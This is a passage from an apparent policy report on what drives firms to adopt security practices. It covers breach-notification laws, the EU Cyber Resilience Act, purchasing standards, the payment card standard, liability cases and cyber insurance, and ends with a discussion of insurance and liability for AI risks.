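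Equifax also met the three conditions, and it changed a great deal. Other companies could see the same cause and install the same free patch, but Equifax paid for the breach, so their managers could read about it, check one application and go back to their other work. Amazon was not a well-known victim of Aurora, as Google was, but it still built stronger protection, probably because its business depended on persuading strangers to trust it with their data.

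A handful of cases cannot establish these conditions, particularly since the same cases suggested them, but the conditions are consistent with the gap between victims and their peers. An event shows every firm in an industry the cause and often the remedy, but usually only the victim bears the costs, unless customers, insurers or a government impose costs on other firms.

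## Regulation and imposed standards as a driver

A firm that has never suffered a breach may still improve its security if a government or a powerful business partner makes neglect expensive. RAND, a research organisation, studied security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that agencies and industry groups had introduced the rules because they believed market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards.

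Such rules work through at least four mechanisms.

| Instrument | What the firm must do | What it risks by refusing | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to disclose | Tell people when it loses their data | Fines and lawsuits | California's breach notification law |
| Duty to carry out a process | Follow certain steps in building and maintaining a product | Fines, or a ban on selling the product | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
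| Condition of sale to government | Prove or declare that its product meets a standard | Losing government customers | The Orange Book and US supplier attestations |
| Private standard enforced by contract | Meet a standard written by its business partners | Fees, or losing the partner's services | The payment card industry's standard |

### Breach notification

In April 2002 intruders broke into a California state data centre that held payroll records for about 265,000 state employees, who did not hear about it for weeks. That year the legislature passed a law, in effect since 1 July 2003, that requires businesses and state agencies to tell Californians when an unauthorised person has probably obtained certain unencrypted personal data, such as Social Security numbers.

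The law makes poor security more expensive without requiring any particular security practice. Citicorp could keep quiet about its robbery in 1994, but a company with Californian customers now has to write to them when their data is stolen. The exemption for encrypted data also gives firms a direct financial reason to encrypt. Suppose a company has 1,000 laptops, and each year a thief steals one that holds the records of 20,000 customers. At $2 a letter, notifying them costs $40,000 a year. Encrypting every laptop at $20 each costs $20,000 once, so the company saves $20,000 in the first year.

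In February 2005, California was still the only state that required companies to notify people of data breaches. That month, the data broker ChoicePoint told about 35,000 Californians that criminals posing as legitimate businesses had obtained their records. Officials in other states wanted to know whether their own residents were affected, and ChoicePoint notified about 110,000 more people. More than half of the states had passed a notification law by the end of 2006, within about two years of the first letters. By 2009, 45 states had one, but the last five took until 2018, 15 years after California's law took effect.

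States adopted their laws at different times, so Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti could estimate the laws' effect on identity theft by comparing changes in states that had a law with changes in states that did not yet have one. Their 2011 study used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. If complaints rose from 80 to 90 per 100,000 people in states with a law and from 80 to 96 in states without one, for example, the estimated reduction would be about 6%. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. Breaches caused at most about 35% of known identity thefts, so the reduction in all identity theft would be about 2%.

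The benefit is modest, but the law costs little, and the estimate could be too high or too low. Many victims never complain to the commission, and a breach letter may prompt some people to report a theft they would otherwise have ignored, which would hide part of the benefit. The study also measured harm rather than security practices. Identity theft could have fallen because firms protected data better or because customers who received a letter watched their accounts more closely, and only the first would show that disclosure drives adoption.

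### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets cybersecurity rules for manufacturers of most hardware and software products sold in the EU. It became law in late 2024, but manufacturers have three years to prepare for most of it. According to Stanislavova's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the timetable had not changed as of December 2026. Reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, and the main duties follow on 11 December 2027.

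A manufacturer that learns somebody is exploiting a flaw in one of its products must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For other severe security incidents, the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification, according to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026). These duties also cover products that were already on sale, even if the manufacturer leaves them unchanged.

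The main duties apply from December 2027. Manufacturers may not put a product on the market with a known exploitable flaw, and they must ship products with secure default settings. They must also keep track of the software components in each product and provide free security updates, in most cases for at least five years. The update requirement matters because even users who patch promptly remain exposed if no one has written a fix.

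Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €4 billion could be fined up to €100 million, and one with sales of €10 million could in theory be fined more than a year's revenue. Regulators are unlikely to fine a small firm that much for a minor lapse, but the maximum fine is much larger than the median breach cost that Romanosky found.

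Most manufacturers will assess their own compliance. Only higher-risk products, such as firewalls and smart cards, need an independent check. Self-assessment keeps costs down for makers of simple products, but it lets a careless company sign the declaration without doing much of the work, at least until a national authority investigates.

Detailed guidance on complying with the Cyber Resilience Act is arriving late. The first supporting technical standard appeared on 18 November 2026, less than 13 months before the main duties begin, and more than 30 are in preparation, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. The first sets out general principles, and standards for particular products will follow. A company making smart locks may have to design next year's model before it knows exactly how to demonstrate compliance. The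 delay probably hurts small firms most, because large ones can hire people to follow the drafts.

### Selling to the American government

Governments can also use their own purchases to influence what companies make. The American government has tried this with computer security since the 1980s, with disappointing results.

Computer security became a practical problem in the 1960s, when several people could use one machine at the same time and defence and intelligence agencies had to keep ordinary users away from classified data. Many experts were sure the answer was to set standards and test products against them. Baker, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, calls this approach "at best a partial success".

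The Orange Book, which the Department of Defense issued in 1983, was the most ambitious early attempt to impose a computer security standard. It ranked systems from D, the lowest, to A1, the highest. A C2 system needed individual logins and a record of what each user did. B-level systems also labelled files by secrecy, so that a user with a low clearance could not read a secret document. For an A1 rating, the maker had to verify the system's design mathematically. Government evaluators examined each product before rating it.

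Commercial customers had little use for the higher levels. A bank worries more about an employee changing an account balance than about a clerk with the wrong clearance reading a secret file. Evaluation was also too slow for a market in which products changed every few years, so customers who insisted on rated products had to buy old ones. Windows NT 4.0, released in 1996, received its C2 rating in December 1999, less than three months before Microsoft released its successor.

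Even the government was not a dependable buyer of rated products. A 1987 policy required agencies to have C2-level protection by 1992, but many continued to buy unrated products that were newer or cheaper. Digital Equipment Corporation spent most of the 1980s developing a system meant for the A1 rating. It cancelled the system in 1990, after customers had tried it, because too few wanted to buy it. Lipner, who later helped create Microsoft's SDL, ran the project.

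The Orange Book had some success, since individual logins and audit records became normal in commercial operating systems. But logins might have spread without it, because any computer that several people share needs them. The mathematical verification that distinguished the top rating hardly spread.

The government tried a lighter approach after the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which intruders hid malicious code in an update to network software that many agencies used. An executive order in May 2021 led to a memorandum in September 2022 telling agencies to obtain a statement from each software supplier that it followed NIST's guidance on secure development. According to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026), the standard form for these statements appeared only in March 2024, almost three years after the order.

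On 23 January 2026, less than two years after publishing the form, the government dropped the requirement. *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) called the process "unproven and burdensome" and said it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies may still ask for the form, but each now decides what proof to require.

Suppliers had some warning. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) recounts that the administration had already withdrawn a plan to write the attestations into federal procurement rules, and that many in the industry took this as a sign that it disliked the attestations. A firm that had put off the work until then saved money by waiting. If that happens often, firms will reasonably expect that the next purchasing rule may be withdrawn too.

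Lipner, in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, disputes that the form was a burden. He now directs SAFECode, a software industry group, and argues that any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly have met the requirements already. He worries that separate demands from each agency will take up time that suppliers could spend on making software more secure. Neither he nor Vought offers measurements of what the attestations cost or achieved. If Lipner is right about mature companies, the policy could have changed practice only at other companies.

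### The payment card standard

The payment card industry has more control over its business partners than the American government has over software companies, because most shops cannot do without card payments. Its security standard, PCI DSS, dates from December 2004 and has twelve main requirements, including protecting stored card data and regularly testing security systems.

Visa and the other card networks enforce the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) through the banks that process merchants' card payments. A network can fine a bank if one of its merchants does not comply, and the bank passes the fine on to the merchant under their contract. The largest merchants need an on-site assessment every year, while most small ones complete a self-assessment questionnaire.

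Most of the largest American merchants formally complied with the standard within three years. Threat modelling has spread far more slowly. The two practices differ in many ways, but Visa's deadline and fines for these merchants are a plausible reason for much of the difference in speed.

Staying compliant was harder. Verizon, which assesses companies against the standard, has published the share of companies its assessors found to be meeting every requirement between annual assessments.

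| Year | Companies meeting every requirement at an interim check |
|---|---|
| 2012 | 7.5% |
| 2014 | 20.0% |
| 2016 | 55.4% |
| 2018 | 36.7% |
| 2019 | 27.9% |
| 2020 | 43.4% |

Compliance fell by half between 2016 and 2019, even though the contract requiring it was in force throughout. Some of the change may come from the mix of companies, since these were Verizon's customers and not a random sample. Full compliance is also a strict measure. If 90% of companies met each of the twelve requirements, and failures were independent, only 0.9^12, or 28%, would meet all twelve. The 2019 figure is therefore compatible with companies doing most of what the standard requires. But an attacker needs only one weakness, and a company that passes in March and falls behind on patching in June is vulnerable for the rest of the year.

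### Regulated industries compared

If regulation makes firms start sooner, regulated industries should have older security programmes. In BSIMM's 2018 edition, the average software security group was 5.4 years old in financial services, 3.1 in insurance and 2.5 in healthcare. McGraw and colleagues attribute the difference to large financial firms, which in their experience reacted to regulatory changes and started much earlier than insurance and healthcare firms.

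But they also describe all three industries as highly regulated, so being regulated cannot by itself explain why finance was ahead. Financial regulators may have asked more specific questions about software or enforced their rules more strictly. Thieves can also exploit flaws in a bank's software to steal money directly, which gives banks a reason to start early even without a regulator. The averages come from only 50 financial firms, 10 insurers and 19 healthcare firms.

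The same edition shows which activities firms in each industry carried out. Independent software vendors (companies whose main business is selling software) are a useful comparison because fewer of them answer to a specialised regulator.

| Activity | Financial services (50) | Insurance (10) | Healthcare (19) | Software vendors (42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a software security policy | 37 (74%) | 5 (50%) | 10 (53%) | 18 (43%) |
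| Requires security sign-off | 23 (46%) | 2 (20%) | 4 (21%) | 9 (21%) |
| Hires outside penetration testers | 45 (90%) | 10 (100%) | 16 (84%) | 36 (86%) |
| Reviews designs of high-risk applications | 10 (20%) | 2 (20%) | 3 (16%) | 15 (36%) |
| Has a defined process for analysing designs | 4 (8%) | 2 (20%) | 2 (11%) | 8 (19%) |

Financial firms were well ahead on policies and sign-offs, which an examiner can easily inspect, while software vendors were ahead on design review, which takes scarce expertise and is difficult for an outsider to judge. Regulation may have pushed financial firms towards work that produces documents. Another explanation is that vendors have more reason to study their designs, because a design flaw in a vendor's product affects all of its customers. Hiring penetration testers was common everywhere, with or without a specialised regulator.

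More recent evidence concerns the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components. When researchers find a flaw in a widely used component, a company with such lists can look up which of its products use that component. The 2018 edition had just added a related activity and recorded it at none of its 120 firms, probably in part because assessors had only begun to look for it.

In the 2026 edition, nearly 30% more organisations produced these lists than before, and Black Duck (2026) links the rise to government mandates. It also reports that more than 40% more firms made it easier for outsiders to report flaws, which it attributes to the European Cyber Resilience Act and American government demands. Both figures are relative increases, so a rise from 30 firms to 39 would count as 30%. Black Duck sells tools for managing software components and benefits when customers feel pressure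 from regulators. Still, the timing fits its explanation, because the European act was already law and the American attestation policy was still in force when assessors collected most of the data.

The two governments have since moved in different directions, which will help test Black Duck's explanation. American agencies may now choose whether to ask for ingredient lists, although the government still advises on them. *CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance* (Smith, 2026) reports that in July 2026 CISA updated its description of what a list should contain. European duties to track components begin in 2027. If mandates are the main cause, the lists should spread faster among firms that sell in Europe than among those selling only in the United States. If they spread at the same pace in both groups, customers or cheaper tools probably matter more.

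### Certificates and breaches

Critics of security rules can point to many companies that passed an assessment and then lost their customers' data. Besides Target, they include Heartland Payment Systems, a card processor that passed its card industry assessment in 2008, the year thieves were stealing about 130 million card numbers from it. *Moving Fast and Breaking Things* (Fiebig, 2019) reports that Equifax claimed to hold a certificate under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security.

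After the Heartland theft, Visa defended the standard by saying that no breached company had been found fully compliant at the time of its breach. This defence is weak because investigators who search a breached network for violations will usually find some, and Verizon's figures suggest that they would also find some at most companies that had not been breached.

Certification can reduce breaches even if many of the breached firms were certified. Suppose that 800 of an industry's 1,000 large firms hold a certificate, and that 5% of these suffer a breach each year, compared with 10% of the other 200. Certified firms will have 40 breaches and uncertified firms 20, so two-thirds of the victims will hold a certificate even though certified firms are half as likely to suffer a breach. To judge a standard, researchers need the breach rate in both groups, and they must account for the possibility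 that careful firms are more likely to seek a certificate.

Fiebig thinks the Equifax breach happened because companies face too many overlapping standards. He suggests that Equifax may have assumed its certificate meant it was doing enough, while nobody had set up a system to notice a missing patch and alert a more senior person. This is speculation about Equifax, but a certificate can give false assurance, because an ISO 27001 auditor examines how a company manages security and does not test every server. Fiebig would start again with a short set of rules drawn from public investigations of incidents. The fine for a first violation would be small and would double with each further violation. If the first fine were 0.1% of revenue, the sixth would be 3.2%.

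The Dutch practitioners feared that requiring threat modelling would turn it into a formality, and this concern deserves some weight because they knew their own developers. But voluntary threat modelling had not worked especially well for them either, since most teams never updated their threat models.

Lipner makes the best case for a minimum standard. With a single set of required practices, agencies knew what to expect from any supplier that had signed the form, so they did not have to use their few software experts to write their own requirements. If suppliers sign honestly, this addresses Anderson's problem of buyers who cannot tell good software from bad. The card standard also offers some support, since it got large retailers to meet specific requirements within a few years, although many later fell out of compliance.

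A mandatory minimum standard probably works best when an outsider can easily check compliance. An inspector can see whether a laptop is encrypted, whether every unit of a product ships with the same default password, or whether a company sent its notification letters. Judging a threat model is harder because it takes someone who understands the product almost as well as its designers do. If a rule requires threat models, every firm will produce the documents, but the careful analysis will come mainly from firms that wanted to do it anyway.

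### Whether law leads or follows

Most of these rules followed the practice of leading firms. Microsoft made threat modelling compulsory almost two decades before American device regulators asked for it, and New York required financial firms to have a CISO 22 years after Citicorp hired one. *NIST's Software Un-Standards* (Choi, 2025) quotes the law professor William McGeveran, who sees a "broad consensus among security experts" about the main elements of a company's duty to protect data. Legislators can draw on this kind of consensus, but it takes years to form, and by then the leading firms have usually adopted the practices.

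The same rule can still reach other firms before they have adopted the practice. Many makers of cheap connected devices have never promised five years of updates, so the Cyber Resilience Act may change a great deal at a manufacturer of baby monitors even if it changes little at Microsoft. Whether a law comes before or after adoption therefore depends on the firm, and its main effect is likely to be on the long period between adoption by the leading firms and adoption by most firms.

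Breach notification is an exception, because even large and capable companies had little reason to announce their own failures before a law made them. Without one, leading firms might never have set an example. The Orange Book also set requirements before the market had adopted them, but with much less success. California required companies to send a letter, which any of them could do, and applied the duty to all of them at once. The Orange Book's higher levels required technology that hardly anyone had built, and the one customer they were meant to serve often bought other products.

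## Liability and insurance as drivers

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Regulators tell firms in advance what they must do, but a court decides whether a firm is liable only after someone has suffered a loss and sued. A firm that expects such lawsuits has a reason to take precautions that no regulation requires. If it buys insurance against those lawsuits, the insurer also has a reason to care about the firm's precautions.

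### Learned Hand's test

Many of these lawsuits depend on whether the defendant was negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care. The best-known test for negligence comes from a dispute over a barge, the *Anna C*, which broke loose in New York harbour in January 1944, hit a tanker and began to leak. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was on board to call them because its attendant had left 21 hours earlier.

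The American judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, wrote that a barge owner's duty depends on the probability of harm (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner is careless if it leaves out a precaution for which:

B < P × L

Hand concluded that the owner should have had somebody aboard during working hours, so it could not recover its full loss from the other companies involved.

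Suppose a firm has a 5% chance each year of an intrusion that would cost $4 million, and login protection costing $50,000 a year would cut the chance to 3%. The protection would reduce the firm's expected annual loss by $80,000 (2% of $4 million), which is more than it costs, so the firm would be careless to go without it.

P has to be the reduction in probability, because a precaution's benefit is only the harm it prevents. The firm's total expected loss is $200,000 a year, but the firm would not be careless if it refused a $150,000 system that prevents only $80,000 of harm. It also would not have to spend another $50,000 on a tool that cuts the probability from 3% to 2%, since that saves only $40,000.

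Liability can change a firm's decision because L includes other people's losses. If $1 million of the $4 million would fall on the firm and $3 million on its customers, then without liability the login protection saves the firm only $20,000 a year, and it will not spend the $50,000. If customers could always recover their losses, the protection would save the firm the full $80,000. The protection is worth its price to the firm only if customers can expect to recover at least half of their losses, since at half it saves the firm $20,000 in its own losses and $30,000 in payments to customers.

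### The tugs without radios

Firms accused of carelessness often reply that they did what everybody else in their trade did. Judge Learned Hand rejected that defence in the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932).

In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges north from Virginia when a gale off New Jersey sank two of the barges. Four other tugs on the same route had already taken shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater, and three of their captains testified that they had received weather reports by radio. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had only their captains' own radios, which did not work properly. The captain of the *Montrose* admitted that he would certainly have taken shelter if he had heard the reports.

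The appeals court held the tugs unseaworthy because they lacked working radios. Only one towing company supplied its tugs with sets, but Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and that the courts must decide what precautions are required. A suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable. Since some in the trade had thought it necessary, the court could conclude that they were right and the others too slack.

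The trial evidence in *The T.J. Hooper* indicated that radio was already common on tugs, although lawyers often describe the case as one in which most of the trade had no radios. In the original ruling, Coxe (1931) recorded one captain's estimate that 90% of coastwise tugs had effective sets. Many of these sets belonged to the captains, and most owners had failed to supply radios and keep them working. Coxe held the tugs liable because radio was close to universal practice, while Hand reached the same result without relying on custom.

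Hand's reasoning can speed up adoption because it makes waiting risky. If custom were a complete defence, every firm would be safe as long as most of its competitors did nothing. Under Hand's rule, once a few firms have shown that a precaution is practical, a court may find the others negligent for not taking it. *The T.J. Hooper* is not evidence that the rule sped up the adoption of radios, however, because they were widespread before the storm and the final ruling came four years after it.

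Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to AI in *Catastrophic Liability*. They argue that voluntary standards, such as NIST's framework for managing AI risks, already have potential legal force in the United States because a court could use them to decide what reasonable care requires. But a court can do this only if a case gets that far, and lawsuits over software rarely have.

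### Why software makers seldom pay

The cargo owners in 1928 had lost coal, a physical good with a market price, and the captains' own testimony connected the loss to the missing radios. Victims of bad software seldom have a case this clear. Courts let people sue when software injures them. Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, cites lawsuits over a heart monitor that burned a patient's heart and a computer chip that stalled a truck in an intersection. For financial losses, he finds that software developers face essentially no liability. Four obstacles account for most of this.

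**Licence disclaimers.** One day in December 1993, the building contractor Mortenson used a Timberline program to prepare a bid for a hospital project. The program displayed the same error message 19 times that day, and Mortenson later found that its winning bid was about $1.95 million too low. A Timberline memo from May 1993 had already described a bug in the program. But the licence limited damages to the price of the software, and in 2000 the Washington Supreme Court upheld that limit in *M.A. Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software Corp*, even assuming Mortenson had never seen the terms. Mortenson might have lost part of its claim anyway, since it submitted the bid despite the warnings. The ruling had a much wider effect because it let a supplier use licence terms to limit its losses from a flaw it knew about. According to The New Republic's *The Sad State of Software Liability Law*, American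 courts have accepted such terms since about the mid-1990s.

**Purely economic loss.** American law generally does not let people sue for negligence over financial losses unless they also suffered an injury or property damage. The rule applies between strangers because one careless act could otherwise create unlimited claims. When companies have a contract, courts expect them to have negotiated who bears which loss.

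The leading recent example began in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights and sued. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reported that the judge applied the economic loss rule and noted that two sophisticated companies could have agreed to avoid the rule. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) covered the same ruling under a nearly opposite headline, because the judge let Delta try to prove gross negligence, which is much more serious than ordinary carelessness. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reported that the contract might limit CrowdStrike's liability to a few million dollars.

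The rule also varies by state. Musser notes that the judge in the lawsuit over Target's 2013 breach examined the law of eleven states and found that the rule did not automatically bar the claims in six of them.

Victims of a data breach can find it hard to prove harm in court. In *Reilly v. Ceridian* (2011), employees sued a payroll company after a hacker got into a system holding their personal and financial data. Nobody knew whether the hacker had read or copied any of it. A federal appeals court dismissed the case because nobody had yet misused the data and any future harm was hypothetical. Other courts have been more generous to plaintiffs, and some large cases settle, as Equifax's did. But even a customer who suffers fraud may struggle to show where the thief got the card number, especially if several shops had leaked it and each could blame the others.

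Software engineering has no agreed standard of care. A doctor accused of malpractice can be compared with what competent doctors do, but American courts have almost always refused to hold software engineers to a professional standard of this kind since 1989, according to The Texas Lawbook. All software has bugs, so a court needs a way to tell excusable bugs from careless ones. Vumetric's *On Software Liabilities* (2024) summarises a proposal by the lawyer Jim Dempsey, who concluded that the question "How buggy is too buggy?" would arise in every field of law he examined. He found existing guidance on software development too indefinite to answer it. Experts may broadly agree on what a good security programme contains, but a judge has to decide whether missing one particular flaw was careless.

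The Biden administration called for a software liability law in 2023, but Congress has not passed one. Musser thinks most proposals are misdirected because they would make developers pay only for flaws that attackers exploit. CrowdStrike would not be liable for the update it apparently rushed out untested. The small Ukrainian company whose accounting software Russian-backed hackers used to spread the NotPetya malware in 2017 could be liable, although it almost certainly could not have stopped them. He would instead treat software development like a profession and let only a developer's direct customers, or those close to it, sue for malpractice. This would limit the size of claims, but most of the people whose data a customer stores could not sue.

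### The Federal Trade Commission and Wyndham

A government agency can avoid several of these obstacles because it does not have to prove an individual customer's loss and is not bound by a licence. Since 2005 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has treated very poor data security as an unfair business practice. Most companies settled, but the hotel company Wyndham contested its case, which led to the Third Circuit's decision in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015).

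Hackers broke into Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the FTC, they took card data from more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. The agency alleged that Wyndham had stored card numbers in readable text and put no firewall at critical points in its network. It had connected one hotel to the network even though the hotel's operating system had not had a security update in more than three years. At another hotel, the user name and password for remote access were both "micros", the name of the system's maker.

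Wyndham argued that nobody had told it which security measures the law required. The court replied that the law bans practices that cause consumers substantial injury they cannot reasonably avoid, unless the benefits outweigh the injury. This calls for a cost-benefit analysis that closely resembles Hand's formula, weighing the probability and size of the harm against the cost of better security. The court accepted that there would be borderline cases but did not think this was one, particularly after the second break-in. At this stage it had to assume that the FTC's allegations were true, so it did not decide whether Wyndham had broken the law.

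Wyndham settled that December. It paid no fine but accepted regular security audits under a 20-year order. FTC enforcement has clear limits as a driver of adoption. The agency brings few cases, and, as Musser points out, its penalties do not compensate the victims. In 2018 another appeals court threw out the FTC's order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because it demanded a reasonable security programme without specifying what that meant. The general standard that had been enough to warn Wyndham was too vague for an order that a court might have to enforce.

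### The European Union's new liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which replaces a 1985 directive, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software as a product, whether it comes inside a device or on its own. It imposes strict liability, meaning that a person harmed by a defective product does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless.

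| Obstacle | What the directive changes | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Licence disclaimers | Manufacturers cannot exclude or limit this liability by contract | Contracts still govern losses outside the directive |
| Purely economic loss | People can claim for destroyed or corrupted data, as well as for injury and damaged property | Lost profits, and data or property used only for work, are not covered |
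| Proof of harm | Courts can order manufacturers to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect or its effect when proof is excessively difficult | The claimant must still show damage, and a privacy breach alone does not count |
| No agreed standard of care | Courts ask whether the product was as safe as people were entitled to expect, including its cyber security | Courts must still work out what people may expect |

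None of the American claimants described above would clearly benefit. Mortenson and Delta are companies, and only individuals can claim under the directive. The Ceridian employees' data may have leaked but was not destroyed. The directive would help someone whose smart heater caught fire after an attack, or who lost family photographs to a defective backup program.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive may affect safety practices most through its treatment of updates. A manufacturer is liable for a defect caused by a missing security update if supplying the update was within its control, and it cannot reduce what it owes the victim by blaming the hacker who exploited the flaw. Once the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act apply, breaching them will also help claimants, because courts must presume a defect if a product violates a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of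 harm the claimant suffered. A manufacturer can still escape liability by showing that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states can restrict this defence.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers AI systems but exempts free software developed outside a commercial activity. The European Commission has withdrawn a second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* describes as an attempt to give people harmed by AI the same protection as people harmed by other technologies. The revised directive has no track record yet, and the first judgments under it are probably years away.

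### How insurance can change behaviour

Insurance can weaken the effect of liability or strengthen it. Suppose the firm in the earlier example insures the whole $4 million loss. If the premium depends only on its revenue, the firm has no financial reason to spend $50,000 on the login protection. Economists call this moral hazard. If the insurer cuts the premium by $80,000 for firms with the protection, the firm gains $30,000 by installing it. The insurer can also refuse to cover firms that lack it.

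Cyber insurance grew out of breach notification requirements. Once companies had to tell people about leaks, customers sued, and legal fees became a large part of the cost of a breach. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, cite a 2015 study by the Ponemon Institute in which the average breached firm spent $1.07 million on legal costs and $170,000 on notifying people. Insurers first covered such costs and later added coverage for ransomware and other attacks.

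Ransomware then led insurers to demand more of their customers. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) recounts that claims jumped unexpectedly in 2019 and 2020, and that insurers doubled or tripled many firms' premiums. During 2021 and 2022, many insurers also made multifactor authentication a condition of cover, typically for remote access, email and administrators' accounts. Policies are private contracts, so it is hard to say what share of them required it in any given year.

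At least one insurer has gone to court to enforce a requirement for multifactor authentication. In July 2022 Travelers asked an American court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack in May. Travelers said the company had claimed to use multifactor authentication widely but had used it only for its firewall. Within weeks, the two sides agreed to cancel the policy. The case gave other firms a strong reason to check their answers on insurance applications, though it shows that Travelers had not verified the company's claim before selling the policy.

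Tech Policy Press credits insurers' worries with making multifactor authentication an industry mainstay. That is plausible for larger firms, but fewer than half of British businesses used it even in late 2025. Insurers' demands affect only firms that want cover. Among clients of the insurance broker Marsh, 47% bought cyber insurance in 2020, up from 26% in 2016, according to the US Government Accountability Office. Microsoft and other suppliers were also promoting multifactor authentication in the same years, so some firms would have adopted it without an insurer's demand.

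The evidence that these demands reduced claims is thin. In 2023 Marsh McLennan, the broker's parent company, compared clients' answers to security questionnaires with their later incidents. Multifactor authentication helped mainly where clients used it for all remote access, administrators' accounts and sensitive data. Clients without that coverage were about 1.4 times as likely to suffer a successful attack. This effect is much smaller than the one Microsoft found for individual accounts, as expected, since attackers can also enter a company through unpatched software. The true effect may be smaller still, because firms that protect every login probably have other good security practices too.

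Insurers' better financial results do not show that insurance prevents attacks either, because higher prices alone can improve those results. If an insurer collects $100 million in premiums and pays out $70 million in claims, its loss ratio is 70%. If it doubles its prices and claims stay the same, the ratio falls to 35%.

### Whether insurance made firms safer

Josephine Wolff, a cyber security policy scholar at Tufts University, and Daniel Schwarcz, an insurance law professor, argue that cyber insurance did little to improve security. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the market, in the hope that insurers would spread good practices as fire insurers had spread sprinklers. The idea was that insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked, offer discounts for them and update their requirements every year, much faster than a regulator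 could.

Schwarcz and Wolff give several reasons why cyber insurers gave firms little reward for better security. Firms did not have to report most incidents, and attackers kept changing their methods, so old claims were a poor guide to new ones. Insurers relied on long questionnaires that could not show whether a firm had set up its encryption properly. An insurer that insisted on a thorough inspection risked losing the customer to a less demanding competitor. Most insurers therefore priced policies mainly by revenue and industry.

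Lawyers can make it harder to learn from incidents. Insurers often supply a lawyer to oversee the investigation after an attack, and some of these lawyers prefer not to record which safeguards were missing, because the victims could use that record in court. Fear of liability can therefore reduce the evidence about which precautions work, even though it is supposed to encourage precautions.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same problems with AI, often in a worse form. Data on AI harms are scarce, systems change quickly, and experts disagree about which safeguards work. Many firms also depend on the same few models, so one fault could affect a large share of an insurer's customers at once. Schwarcz and Wolff exclude risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and frequent enough to count. For most other AI risks, they want governments to require incident reports, tests and audits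 before harm occurs.

Trout (2026) gives the best reply to Schwarcz and Wolff in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, although he did the research before he joined it. He points out that cyber insurers have recently begun to scan customers' systems continuously, and that they now agree on requiring multifactor authentication and tools that detect attacks on individual computers. On this view, Schwarcz and Wolff describe an immature market, and insurers have started to solve its worst problems.

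Trout also argues that crude prices are better than none. A premium based on size and scale of use still rises as a company deploys more AI, so the company pays for some of the risk in advance. Insurers can test an AI system cheaply by attacking it themselves, rather than waiting for years of claims. A shortage of accidents does not always prevent good pricing either. By the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right. A government report had estimated one per 20,000 years.

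Trout makes a stronger case that insurers can learn than that they will learn in time. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, and even then insurers lacked a reliable way to verify customers' controls. Insurers often cannot see which AI models a customer uses or for what. Multifactor authentication was also unusually easy for insurers to require because the technology already existed and experts agreed that it worked, whereas no AI safeguard has comparable support yet.

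Insurance also depends on liability. In *Liability and Insurance Comments*, Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California working group that without liability, insurance would probably not make AI companies bear the costs of their risks. A company that does not expect to pay for harm has little reason to buy cover, and its insurer has little reason to prevent the harm. Trout largely agrees and favours liability without proof of fault for AI catastrophes. He also proposes that AI companies form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, so that each company has a financial interest in the others' safety.

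The largest AI companies may not use outside insurers. They have had trouble buying enough cover, and some have considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims, according to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026). Trout concedes that a company that insures itself gets almost no independent check on its conduct. Wary business customers may want proof of insurance before they buy from smaller suppliers of AI products, so insurers may have more influence over these suppliers than over the frontier developers whose models the suppliers use.

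## Falling costs, defaults and customer demand as drivers

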